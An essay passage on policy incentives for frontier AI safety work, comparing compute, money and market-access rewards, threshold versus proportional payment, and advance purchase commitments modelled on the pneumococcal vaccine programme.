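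If a government pays companies to report dangerous capabilities they discover, it may also speed up their rivals. Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that such a warning also tells competitors how far the company has got. In Ding's model, a larger subsidy can produce more warnings but also make each one more likely to speed up a rival. Adding a confidential channel for reports can make rivals less likely to respond to each public warning. A payer that rewards disclosure should probably accept some reports in private, even though outsiders would then find it harder to check what it was paying for.

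### How large would the reward have to be?

Money is a weak reward for the biggest companies because they spend so much. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Not all of this is for AI, and some of the data centres serve other developers. But a $100 million safety prize would equal about four hours of Alphabet's planned capital spending.

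A reward has to be large compared with the cost of earning it, even if it is small compared with the company's budget. In the earlier licensing example, $100 million of safety work raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so a cash reward of just over $333 million would make the work worthwhile. Alphabet spends that much in about 14 hours. If the work also delayed a $2 billion release by a month, the company would lose about $167 million in sales as well, and the reward would have to be about $890 million, nearly 90 times the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre. A foundation could afford to pay for a few narrow results, but not for months of delay at every frontier company.

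Compute can be worth more to a developer than its price. Gan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, demand for compute has historically exceeded what the company had available. Adding 10% to the compute in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX would cost about $310 million a month at the full rate. A company that could not otherwise get those chips might value them at much more.

But somebody has to order the chips before anyone knows whether the developer will reach the milestone. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. A supplier offering conditional compute would have to keep the chips idle in the meantime or lend them to another customer, who might not want to give them back.

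Market access is by far the largest of the three rewards, and granting it costs a government nothing. For a frontier developer, it is the only one clearly big enough to justify expensive safety work and long delays.

### Who can offer it, and who gains?

Anyone with a budget can offer money. Only governments can control a whole market, although a large customer can set its own conditions.

Compute lies between money and market access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments can use compute to govern AI because it is detectable and quantifiable, its owners can keep others from using it, and very few companies produce the most advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also notes that outsiders can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough of it. These properties make compute practical to withhold,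 but making access conditional also gives more power to the few suppliers, some of which sell competing models.

All three rewards can favour large firms. If every company that passes a milestone gets 25% more compute, one with a million chips receives 250,000 more and one with 10,000 receives 2,500 more. Giving every company the same amount would avoid this, but the large company might not bother to apply. Market access favours large firms because the cost of qualifying is a smaller share of what their releases are worth. A $20 million evaluation costs 1% of the value of a $2 billion release and 40% of the value of a $50 million one. A regulator can limit the problem by exempting weaker models or charging fees in proportion to sales.

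Some of the models suggest that favouring a leader could improve safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a small compute subsidy to one developer can make disaster more likely, whereas a very large one makes it very unlikely, because the developer is then so far ahead that it can stop worrying about rivals and concentrate on safety. In Gan's racing model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

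The two models are a weak case for creating a monopoly because they leave out what a single dominant AI company could do to prices or politics, and both rest on the assumption that the winner would use its lead sensibly. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. Giving compute to whichever company scores a little better on a safety test could therefore have the same effect.

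| | Compute | Money | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size for a frontier developer | Large when chips are scarce | Usually small | Very large |
| Main side effect | Can speed up dangerous research | The developer can replace its own safety spending | Encourages developers to game the test |
| Who can supply it | A few cloud companies, chipmakers and governments | Governments, foundations, investors | Governments, and large customers for their own purchases |
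| Who gains most | Large firms, if releases are proportional | Small teams, for which it matters most | Firms that can afford to qualify |

Market access is the strongest of the three rewards for frontier developers, and it does not directly give them more chips. Money suits university groups, as well as narrow results that a developer can achieve at low cost. Compute should go mainly to outside safety researchers, who often don't have enough of it. If a developer receives any, the provider should restrict it to safety work and release much less than the measured improvement seems to allow.

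### Thresholds and proportional payment

A payer also has to decide how the reward varies with the result. Permission to sell naturally comes all at once when a model reaches a threshold, while money and compute can rise in proportion to progress.

When the reward is compute, a threshold makes small exaggerations dangerous. Suppose a developer gets 25% more compute if it cuts the risk per unit of compute by at least 20%, and nothing otherwise. It achieves 18% but reports 20%. Total risk then ends up about 2.5% higher than at the start, instead of 18% lower, because the developer got all of the extra compute by overstating the cut by two percentage points.

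Under a proportional rule, the developer might get 1.2% more compute for each percentage point. Total risk would then stay almost the same after an honest report and rise by just under 2% after the false one. The exaggeration would do much less harm, but the extra compute would also cancel nearly all of the safety gain. Releasing 0.6% per point would preserve about half of that gain.

Proportional payment makes sense only when each further unit of improvement is worth roughly the same, which is true of few safety results. Cutting the time a developer needs to stop every copy of its model from 20 minutes to ten is a clear improvement, but cutting it from two minutes to one may hardly matter. For a result like this, fixed payments at a couple of thresholds would probably work better than a payment for each minute saved.

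### Promising to buy what does not exist yet

Both of those arrangements assume that the recipient already knows roughly how to achieve the result. In an advance purchase commitment, the payer instead promises to buy a future product at a set price if anyone makes it. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment in 2009 to buy vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis.

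Manufacturers agreed to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, they received a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose until their share of the fund ran out. GSK and Pfizer signed first, in 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. Each commitment was 15% of the annual target of 200 million doses, so each company could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. An independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the published specification. Apart from a limited purchase guarantee in the first years, manufacturers were paid only if countries ordered the vaccine.

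*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It also reports that coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no advance market commitment. Kremer helped develop the idea of these commitments, so he was not a neutral judge.

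Critics, including the sociologist Donald Light and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that much of the money went to two rich companies for vaccines they had already developed. GSK's vaccine had European approval before the commitment began, and Pfizer's was close to approval, so the commitment can't have caused much of the research behind them. It may have led the companies to build more factory capacity and supply poor countries sooner, but a comparison with one other vaccine can't show how large these effects were. The Serum Institute of India did produce a cheaper vaccine about ten years later, at around $2 a dose, but it also had help from the Gates Foundation, so we can't credit the commitment alone.

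The vaccine experience suggests that these commitments are most useful for a product that is nearly ready and lacks buyers. Some tools for checking AI fit that description. A group of governments could promise to buy 10,000 tamper-resistant network taps at $5,000 each, once a design had survived a month of attempts to break it. The total of $50 million would mean little to Alphabet, but it could be enough to start a small hardware company.

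A payer could also make the money depend on use, as the vaccine commitment did. It might offer the inventor of a new method for finding hidden flaws $10 million each time a developer used it on one of the next 20 frontier models. That would give the inventor a reason to make the method quick and cheap enough for developers to adopt, which a prize for publishing it would not.

This is much harder for the most important safety problems, because the payer has to describe the product before it exists. A method might find every flaw the testers planted and still miss the ones that arise naturally. The payer could let an expert panel update the test each year, but inventors would have to trust the panel not to change the requirements just as they were about to meet them.
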